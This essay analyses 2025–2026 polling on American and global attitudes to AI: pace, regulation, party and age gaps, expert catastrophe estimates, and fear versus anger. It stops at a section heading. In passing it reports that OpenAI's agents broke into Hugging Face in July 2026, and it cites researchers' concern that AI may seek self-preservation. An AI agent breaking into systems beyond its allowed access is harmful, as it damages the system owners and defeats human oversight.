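Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, 64% said so, 8% said it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also reports that about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said this of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to Boston 25 News. Respondents could have rated every goal as important, so the lower ratings suggest that innovation and competition with China matter less to them.

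In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and about a third had no view. The poll came just after the companies themselves called for a slowdown. Since 69% of respondents had followed that news, some may have been endorsing an idea they had just heard from the industry's leaders. But people wanted a slower pace before those calls. In a Fox News poll taken well before the midterm elections, six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly.

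Support for regulation is broader still. In June and July, 68% told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. In May, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). *Common Ground 2026* (Voice of the People, 2026) tested more concrete proposals in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, and found that large majorities of both parties favoured a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI.

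Many of the same people doubt that the government can regulate AI properly. In the Fox poll, 63% lacked faith in its ability to do so. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle the issue, while little more than a fifth trusted the Democrats and a similar share trusted the Republicans. This is a problem for campaigners, because voters who want AI regulated but expect the government to do it badly have less reason to write to their senators.

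### Slower, but still ahead of China

In mid-September, CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults. Most wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which seems to conflict with wanting a slowdown.

These views can be consistent. Someone may think the country is far enough ahead to slow down and still lead, and may also want China to slow down, which is the purpose of the treaty that Stop The AI Race demands. But CBS's respondents didn't have to choose between the two aims, and some may never have weighed them against each other.

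When pollsters made people choose between developing AI carefully and staying ahead of other countries, large majorities chose caution. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

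Those results make it hard to argue that Americans put the race first, but they are weaker evidence of how much Americans would give up to slow down. Few people will oppose developing something "safely and responsibly", and neither choice specified how much slower careful development would be or whether the country would lose its lead. President Trump already argues that slowing down would give China an advantage, and support for a slowdown might shrink if voters came to believe him.

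### Differences between the parties

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the gap had closed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt this way. A year later, the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats.

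This is another reason Pew's national figure has looked so steady. If the parties are about equal in size, the 2023 national share of 52% and gap of 15 points mean that Republicans were near 60% and Democrats near 45%. Since then, Republicans have fallen by about ten points and Democrats have risen by about as much.

Partisan loyalty is an obvious explanation for the change by party. President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, favours fast AI development and has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and voters often follow their party's leader. General discontent might have had a similar effect. In the Ipsos poll of August 2026, 91% of Democrats said the country was on the wrong track, compared with 40% of Republicans, and people who think everything is going badly may rate AI poorly too. Young adults also lean Democratic, so the changes by age and by party may partly overlap.

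The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. In the Politico poll, which TheBlaze reports, the pollster sorted people by their 2024 vote instead of by party.

| Poll (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Quinnipiac, March | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| Politico/Public First, September | AI development should pause | 58% (left) | 44% (right) | 14 |
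| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| Quinnipiac, March | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Economist/YouGov, September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Large majorities of both parties are at least somewhat concerned, but Democrats are far more likely to be very concerned. That difference may affect who acts, since mild concern seldom leads people to do things like attend a meeting. Republicans are also more likely to think AI benefits them. In the ABC News poll, 57% of Republicans said AI was good for them personally, while 55% of Democrats said it was bad for them.

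The parties are closer on policy than the table suggests. More than half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast and that the government has done too little about it. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties give high priority to human control and protecting workers. It also found that the environment matters more to Democrats, while economic growth and competition with China matter more to Republicans. A campaign about human control can therefore appeal to voters in either party, but one that leads with the environmental impact of data centres will probably appeal more to Democrats.

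### Age and use of AI

Young adults are clearly the most negative age group when pollsters ask about AI's effect on society, but not when they ask about daily life. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Annenberg found in June and July that 47% of under-30s expected AI's impact on the United States to be negative, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. But when Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life in March, 55% of Generation Z (born 1997–2008) expected more harm than good, as did 58% of baby boomers. Pew also asks about daily life, and the over-65s are still slightly more concerned than the under-30s.

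Worry about jobs may explain some of the difference. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. Young adults have their whole careers ahead of them, so they have the most to lose if entry-level jobs disappear.

People who use AI a lot view it more favourably. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of those who hadn't used or interacted with AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, and 9% expected a positive one. Among heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day, 29% expected each. Even so, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71% of non-users.

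Worry about AI may not fade as more people use it. People who already like AI are more likely to use it, so using it may not be what makes them comfortable with it. In the Annenberg survey, 37% of under-30s were heavy users, compared with 21% of people aged 65 and over, yet the younger group was much more negative about AI. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share expecting it to do more harm than good in their lives rose by 11 points.

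People who feel well informed about AI seem to hold stronger views in both directions. Of people who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But 40% of the first group also expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 22% of the second.

### Other countries

In 2025, half of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, a larger share than in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

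Gallup and Microsoft have since surveyed people in 37 countries about their feelings towards AI, their use of it and their trust in it. Positive emotions outweighed negative ones in every country except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that countries where more people used AI tended to feel better about it, but that the United States was an exception. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, said the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because these countries are rich and use AI widely. Unlike Americans, people in those six countries still reported more positive than negative emotions.

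Diego-Rosell suggested that people who are already stressed or worried may react more negatively to a new technology. That could apply to Egypt and Palestine, and perhaps to the United States, where 69% of adults told Ipsos in August that the country was on the wrong track. Pew had already found Americans more worried about AI than people in many other countries in 2025, so the repeated warnings they heard in 2026 that AI could end all life on Earth, which Gault mentions, can't be the main reason they stand out.

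Diego-Rosell also said that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", but it is too early to be sure. Gallup plans to cover 140 countries, and he had not yet seen results from France or Germany. Two of the three countries where negative emotions prevailed are in the Middle East. The survey's questions also limit what it can show about public views of AI danger. Its measure of trust, for example, covers only whether people believe AI gives accurate information, and a person can trust a chatbot's answers while fearing what more powerful systems will do.

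## How do experts, officials and industry insiders compare with the public?

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view among AI researchers is about "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The institute is a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to go catastrophically wrong. His number comes from a survey, but the question covered more than deaths, and nine in ten of the researchers invited didn't answer it.

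Campaigners care about elite opinion, meaning the views of people with unusual expertise or influence, because journalists quote these people and lawmakers consult them. Elite opinion is harder to measure than public opinion.

### Why elites are hard to survey

Pollsters can pick adults at random from a list of addresses, but nobody keeps a list of AI experts. AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, emails people who publish in leading journals and conferences. For its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (released in September 2026), it emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024, all belonging to people who had published in six such venues the year before. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those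 companies now publish less in these venues. The survey may therefore miss many of the people who know the most advanced systems best.

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, which could skew the results if worried researchers were more likely to answer. Suppose 20% of those invited are very worried and 15% of them reply, compared with 8.75% of everyone else. The overall response rate is still 10%, but very worried people make up 30% of the respondents. In the peer-reviewed report on the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and co-authors found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can compare the respondents' opinions with those of people who never answered.

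Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of AI Impacts' catastrophe question to people attending an event on AI existential risk at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were two years apart, but people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are not a typical group.

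Elites also have reasons to choose their words carefully. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an AI safety event that October, describes university researchers as reluctant to speculate about the distant future and attributes this to the "AI winters", periods when earlier overpromising had given the field a bad name. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press "to sound sensible" (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Others suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger as marketing.

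### What AI researchers think about catastrophe

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Disempowerment covers futures where people survive but have permanently lost control, so a researcher who thought extinction almost impossible could still have answered 10%. Scher's version leaves out disempowerment.

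The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't show how widely the answers vary. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The average was about 18%, well above the median, because some researchers gave very high numbers. For example, if the lower half averaged 3% and the next quarter 13%, the top quarter would have to average about 52%, or roughly even odds.

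The median can also exaggerate change. People asked for a probability tend to give round numbers such as 5% or 10%. In 2023, between a third and a half of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. Once that share passed half, the median jumped from 5% to 10%, which could happen without many researchers changing their minds. The average rose by only about two percentage points.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking the question this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. A University College London survey avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. The team sorted the replies by hand, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3% gave existential risk as their main worry,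 according to Portfolio.

The two surveys are compatible. A researcher may think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about deepfakes, which are already here. The London survey shows that few researchers worry most about extinction, but it can't show how many think extinction is possible, because respondents named only their greatest worry.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with statements about AI on a five-point scale, and their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, with no goals of its own, that people could switch off if it misbehaved. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

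Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Safety researchers gave the statement about overstated risks an average of 1.57, far below academics (3.27) and people in industry (3.57).

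Field found that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. He suggests that explaining such concepts better would help. But researchers who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so their scepticism may have led to their unfamiliarity. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them had been through the same fellowship programme.

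Some experts won't give a probability, so any median estimate leaves them out. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of AI causing extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the chance at 60–80%, while others thought it was low. A third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

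AI Impacts' results give some support to that group. The median date for a 50% chance was 2042 when it asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when it asked when every occupation could be automated. The definitions differ a little, but hardly enough to explain a 56-year gap. Researchers who are this inconsistent about when AI will take over their work may not be much more reliable about whether it will end in catastrophe.

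Researchers do not agree on slowing down either. AI Impacts asked them what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. In the first nine days of October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and another 16% wanted a temporary pause, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Events that summer may have changed researchers' minds, but the question was also different. A sample of 103 would also have a margin of error of nearly ten points even if Cybernews had drawn it at random.

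### Forecasters expect more from AI than the public does

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts, according to Portfolio. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert thought that by 2030 AI was as likely as not to have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

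Even the experts expect slower AI progress than the heads of AI companies do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of such statements. The experts also disagreed widely with one another, which accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts.

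In an earlier tournament, the institute's forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. This is well below AI Impacts' 10%, but it covers only extinction and came from different people, before ChatGPT existed.

### Officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships in the spring of 2022 and again in 2023. About 500 took part each time. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%.

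In the combined results, 57% of these officials thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% did not feel well enough informed to make them. Even so, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules, and 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Universal basic income, which some people propose as an answer to job losses from AI, was the only policy that a majority rejected.

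These surveys are now dated, and they did not cover members of Congress or state legislators. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, a group closer to national power. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most expected AI roughly as capable as a person within a few years. They were also very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though only a "sizable minority" feared very harmful consequences. A group this small can't represent a whole government, and many people in national security deal with threats for a living, which may affect their answers.

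### Why 1,200 signatures are not a survey

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

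The petition doesn't show whether most people who build AI want to slow down, because it counts only those who agreed to sign. If 10,000 people at the four companies could have signed, the 1,200 who did would be 12% of them. The other 8,800 might include people who think the danger is exaggerated, who want an immediate pause and found the statement too timid, who worried about their careers, or who never saw it. A survey would ask a random sample of employees and count every answer.

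Signing the letter also doesn't necessarily mean wanting to slow AI development now, since someone happy with the current pace could still want a way to slow it later if needed. But the letter does show that at least 1,200 people with inside knowledge took the possibility of needing to slow down seriously enough to sign a public statement.

Individual warnings are even less representative. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The non-profit Palisade Research then released videos of 12 current and former lab employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50%.

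Palisade found these people through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Readers can learn from testimony like this what insiders have seen and how they reason, but not how common their views are.

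### Who is more worried, and about what?

The public is much gloomier than experts about AI in general. In a 2025 Pew report, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults, according to Portfolio. Researchers in other countries seem hopeful too. In the University College London survey of researchers in more than 90 countries, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks than benefits, according to Tech Brew (2025).

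The public is more pessimistic about AI than experts are, even though it expects AI to improve more slowly. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about who will benefit. Experts choose to work on AI and often earn a good living from it, while many other people expect it to eliminate jobs. Tech Brew notes that the London survey was done in the summer of 2024, before much of AI's recent progress, so experts may have become less hopeful since.

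The public is probably more pessimistic than researchers about catastrophe, but how much more is unclear because polls of the public differ. In October 2025, a Yahoo News/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In The Argument's 2026 poll of registered voters, only 27% thought extinction likely. Only 26% of researchers gave catastrophe even a 25% chance, even though their question included disempowerment, so no more than 26% can have thought it more likely than not.

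The groups also put different harms first. The table shows the two most common worries that each survey reported.

| Group and survey | Most common | Next |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | AI hacking secure systems: 73% see a high risk | Job losses: 65% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, December 2024 | False information, such as deepfakes: 83% substantially or extremely concerned | Manipulation of public opinion: 77% |
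| AI researchers, Cybernews, October 2026 | Malicious use: 38% call it the main danger of the next ten years | Economic and political upheaval, including concentrated power: 28% |
| US local officials, Hatz and colleagues, 2022–2023 | More surveillance: 83% expect it | More misinformation: 69% |

The surveys measured different things, and each could only rank the harms it asked about, so their percentages are not comparable. Still, most of the top-ranked harms come from people using AI against other people, and both researchers and the public rank loss of control lower. In AI Impacts' survey, 46% of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals, compared with around 70% for dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses. Jobs are near the top of the public's list, while researchers worry more about what AI will do to information. A campaign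 that leads with experts' concerns may therefore miss the harm that many voters care about most.

### Do elites lead public opinion?

Much of the public's fear of AI predates the insiders' warnings of 2026, so the warnings can't have created it. The Yahoo poll came almost a year before Coxon resigned. The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*, a Reuters report, says the public has grown especially alarmed since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Polls from before and after the break-in only partly support this.

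There is little sign that experts simply follow the public either. Often the same event changes the views of both groups. The public and local officials both became more negative about AI after ChatGPT came out, and each could notice it without the other. The July break-in also gave both insiders and voters something new to worry about.

Most voters already thought AI was moving too fast, so elite warnings may do more to make a policy respectable than to make people afraid. A voter who felt uneasy about AI could dismiss a slowdown as unrealistic until the companies themselves asked for one.

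Politicians may have more influence than researchers, because voters trust their own side. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that, on issues that divide the parties, people tend to adopt their party leaders' position and pay less attention to the arguments. The leaders' positions on AI now clearly differ from the researchers' warnings. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that when the laboratories asked for help slowing down, the Trump administration replied that the country couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

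The drop in Republicans' concern about AI since 2023 fits that theory. But most Republican voters still say AI is developing too fast and needs more regulation, so they don't take all their views from Trump. He may have made them less worried about AI without persuading them to support his policy.

Some of the gap over regulation also predates Trump's return to office. In 2023, 84% of Democratic local officials wanted the government to regulate AI, compared with 68% of Republican officials, although the two groups expected similar harms. Among voters that year, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. Republicans have long been warier of government regulation in general, so they could be just as afraid of AI as Democrats and still want fewer rules. Telling some Republicans in a survey experiment what Trump thinks about slowing AI would be a better test of his influence.

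## How many people are afraid of AI, how many are angry, and at whom?

Just under a quarter of American adults say advances in AI scare them, and 31% of Americans aged 14 to 29 say AI makes them angry. These figures come from different questions and age groups, so they don't show which emotion is more common, and most polls don't measure either one.

### Why "concerned" is neither fear nor anger

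In its regular question about concern and excitement, Pew Research Center asks how the increased use of AI "makes you feel". But concern can be a calm judgement as well as a feeling. Someone who lies awake worrying about AI, someone who is furious with OpenAI and someone who just thinks the rules are too loose would probably all say they were more concerned than excited.

In early April 2026, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of ten feelings about advances in AI and let them choose as many as they liked. The list did not include "angry". While 47% chose "concerned", 23% chose "scared", so at least half of the concerned people did not choose "scared". In the same poll, 48% wanted AI to be much more regulated, so at least a quarter of all respondents wanted this but did not choose "scared".

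Fear has hardly changed on this measure. When YouGov (2024) used the same list two years earlier, 22% were scared and 49% concerned. The latest figures are from before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so fear may have risen since.

Other question formats give different results. Stevens Institute of Technology (2023) asked people which one emotion they felt most strongly about AI. The most common answer was concern, at 25%, while 16% had no feelings about AI. Fear and anxiety were separate options, and each got less than 16%. Allowing only one answer hides mixed feelings, which are common. Melbourne Business School's 47-country study, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, found that 68% of respondents were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both.

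Some measures of "fear" record whether people consider AI a threat, which they can do without feeling afraid. For example, the "AI fear gauge" in Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) averages answers to a question about whether AI is a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to the respondent's country.

### Anger among young Americans

The clearest measure of anger about AI covers only young people. For *The AI Paradox* (2026), Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 online between 24 February and 4 March 2026. It worked with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity that funds education, and GSV Ventures, which invests in education companies. The respondents were 877 adults from Gallup's randomly recruited panel and 695 teenagers reached through parents on the panel. The margin of error is 3.6 percentage points.

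Respondents rated five statements beginning "Artificial intelligence makes me" on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with a neutral option. The table gives the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed. The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

| AI makes me… | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Never use AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Not asked | 49 | 69 | 28 |
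| Anxious | Similar to 2026 | 42 | 28 | 60 |
| Angry | 22 | 31 | 18 | 59 |
| Excited | 36 | 22 | 44 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 27 | 18 | 38 | 2 |

The share of respondents who said AI made them angry rose by nine points in a year. If the 2025 survey was as precise as the 2026 one, the margin of error for that change is about 4.5 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be chance. A tendency to agree with whatever a pollster says can't explain it either, because that would also have raised the share who said AI excited them, which fell by 14 points. Walsh (2026) wrote in *Frustration, Skepticism* that both anger and anxiety were growing, but Gallup found that anxiety had held steady.

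Young people who never use AI are more than three times as likely to be angry about it as those who use it every day. These non-users make up 19% of the sample but about 36% of its angry members (0.19 × 0.59 / 0.31). Using AI may make people less angry about it, or angry people may refuse to use it. Daily users' excitement has fallen by 18 points since 2025 and their hope by 11, but they have not become noticeably angrier or more anxious.

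Many angry people are probably also anxious. Among those who never use AI, 60% were anxious and 59% were angry, so between 19% and 59% were both. Gallup doesn't give the actual figure.

These young people were probably not thinking mainly of human extinction. Gallup defined generative AI as technology that creates content on request, such as writing or images, and most of its other questions were about school and work. Eight in ten respondents thought AI tools would likely make learning harder for them. Of those with jobs, 48% said the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. Gallup's Zach Hrynowski suggested that worsening prospects for entry-level workers may be driving the anger, according to Axios. That is plausible, but Gallup did not report asking angry respondents why they were angry.

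The 31% figure can't be applied to all adults, because young adults are the age group most negative about AI on several other questions. A comparable figure for the whole population is hard to find because pollsters who offer respondents a list of emotions usually leave out anger.

### AI in the top ten American fears

Chapman University in California has surveyed Americans about their fears since 2014. AI first appeared in the top ten in its spring 2026 survey of just over 1,200 people. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that 51.9% feared AI harming the political process, which ranked third, and 49.7% feared AI hurting the economy, which ranked seventh. The margin of error was 3.79 points, so the order of the third to tenth fears is very uncertain.

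AI rose in the ranking of Americans' fears largely because people reported less fear of other things. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2% were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, which ranked 17th. A year later, almost the same percentage feared AI's effect on the economy, but that fear ranked seventh. Over that year, fear of corrupt government officials, which came first both times, fell from 69.1% to 61.1%, and fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill fell from 58.9% to 51.8%.

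The two AI fears in the top ten also seem to have been new questions. Fear of AI replacing workers was on both lists, and Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* places it below those two on the 2026 list, among the top 25. Because it ranked below seventh, at most 49.7% of respondents held it, so it rose by no more than half a point between the two lists.

Chapman's figures are about twice the 23% who told YouGov they were scared, probably because Chapman asks about specific harms. Its respondents can also choose only between degrees of fear, so some may be reporting anger as fear. Corrupt officials top Chapman's list of fears year after year, and many people who say they are afraid of them are surely angry at them. People who say they fear AI harming the political process could be angry too, since they may picture somebody using it to cheat.

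### What is the anger aimed at?

Gallup's respondents could say that AI made them angry but not whom they blamed. A student whose classmates cheat with ChatGPT, an illustrator who has lost commissions and someone who thinks OpenAI is risking human lives could all have given the same answer.

In the May poll by CBS News and YouGov, big majorities said AI companies encourage people to use AI because the companies want to gain power and replace human workers. People tend to blame someone more for a harm they think was deliberate, so these answers suggest that many Americans are ready to blame the companies. But someone can think a company wants to replace workers without being angry about it, as an investor who buys its shares might.

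Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has fallen, most of all among young adults. In the Gallup-Bentley University survey, 27% of adults trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to do so, down from 31% in 2025. Among those aged 18 to 29, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Anger among young people rose at about the same time, and each change may have contributed to the other. But the question covers every business that uses AI, from OpenAI to a local employer, so we can't tell whether young adults distrust the companies that build AI or the ones that might replace them with it.

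In early 2025, Morning Consult also found that people tended to see AI as more of a threat in countries where they trusted the technology industry less. Of the 19 countries, the United States had the second-highest level of perceived threat and China the second-lowest. Perceived threat was generally higher in richer countries, perhaps because more of their workers have office jobs that AI could do, so distrust of technology companies may not be the cause.

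Few people seem to have a particular company in mind. Slingshot Strategies, a political consultancy, named six AI companies and asked respondents whether they had strong feelings about any of them. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Palantir and Elon Musk's xAI drew the most negative comments. A campaign that attacks OpenAI by name may therefore first have to explain what OpenAI has done.

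Americans doubt the government too. Two-thirds told CBS News that government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI, and this group was especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs. Majorities of Democrats and independents took this view, while Republicans were divided. It is also unclear whether people would hold the federal government or the states responsible. In a February and March poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and a third weren't sure.

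### Why a named culprit matters

People's options for acting on their anger depend on whom they blame. A worker who blames her employer can go to her union. If she blames OpenAI, she can cancel her subscription or support a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause, and if she blames Congress, she can vote against her representative. Someone angry at AI in general may refuse to use it, as some of the angry non-users Gallup surveyed may already have done. Campaigners for a federal law need people to blame the companies it would restrain or the politicians who haven't passed it.

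Slingshot Strategies found signs that people react differently when they have someone to blame. Its interviewers told respondents that Musk's chatbot Grok had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without their consent, and more than 23,000 of children. The most common reaction was outrage and disgust, at 34%, and many people blamed Musk personally. When the firm described an AI executive's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, the dominant feeling was fear, and 48% expressed either fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers.

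The two questions differed in much more than whether they named a culprit. The images already existed and some showed children, while the job losses were a forecast. Many respondents also had strong opinions about Musk before anyone mentioned Grok. A better test would describe the same images to everyone and name Musk to only a random half. Slingshot's categories also combine outrage with disgust and fear with opposition, so they don't give separate counts of angry or frightened people.

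Anger about AI rose among young people in the year before the AI protests of 2026 grew, while anxiety stayed level, but this doesn't show that anger led people to protest. The 31% of Americans aged 14 to 29 who are angry amount to roughly 20 million people, and very few of them have been to an AI protest. Those who have may differ from the rest in ways that have little to do with anger, such as having a friend who organises protests.

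To compare the two emotions, a pollster would need to find people who are angry but not anxious and people who are anxious but not angry, then check months later which of them had contacted a legislator or joined a protest. Gallup, Chapman and YouGov each asked people how they felt but did not check later what they had done. Even a study with that follow-up would find only a correlation.

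## What does psychology predict that fear and anger will make people do?

Psychologists have several theories about what frightened and angry people do next. The experiments behind these theories dealt with terrorism, smoking, vaccination and other subjects, but not AI. Some of the theories predict how dangerous the world will seem to people, while others predict whether people will look for information, phone a senator or join a protest.

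### How certainty, control and blame separate anger from fear

Appraisal theory holds that people's emotions depend on how they interpret an event. Two people can agree that something bad has happened, yet one is frightened and the other angry because they judge, or appraise, it differently. For anger, *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) singles out judgements about certainty, control and blame.

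A man who finds that an AI agent has emptied his bank account will tend to feel afraid if he can't tell how it got in or whether it will come back. If he is sure what happened, his emotion depends on whom he blames. He will probably be angry if the bank switched off a safeguard to save money, guilty if he gave the agent his password, and sad if nobody could have prevented it. He is also more likely to be angry if he believes he can make the bank pay than if he feels helpless.

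Anger can also come before the judgement that someone is to blame. Lerner and Tiedens describe experiments in which researchers arranged people's faces into angry or sad expressions without revealing the purpose. Those with angry faces were more inclined to blame a person for an unclear event, while those with sad faces blamed circumstances. Blame then makes people angrier, which makes them blame more. *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, by Small, Lerner and Fischhoff, found that Americans prompted to feel angry about the 11 September 2001 attacks gave more causes for them than those prompted to feel sad.

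### Why an angry audience may see less danger

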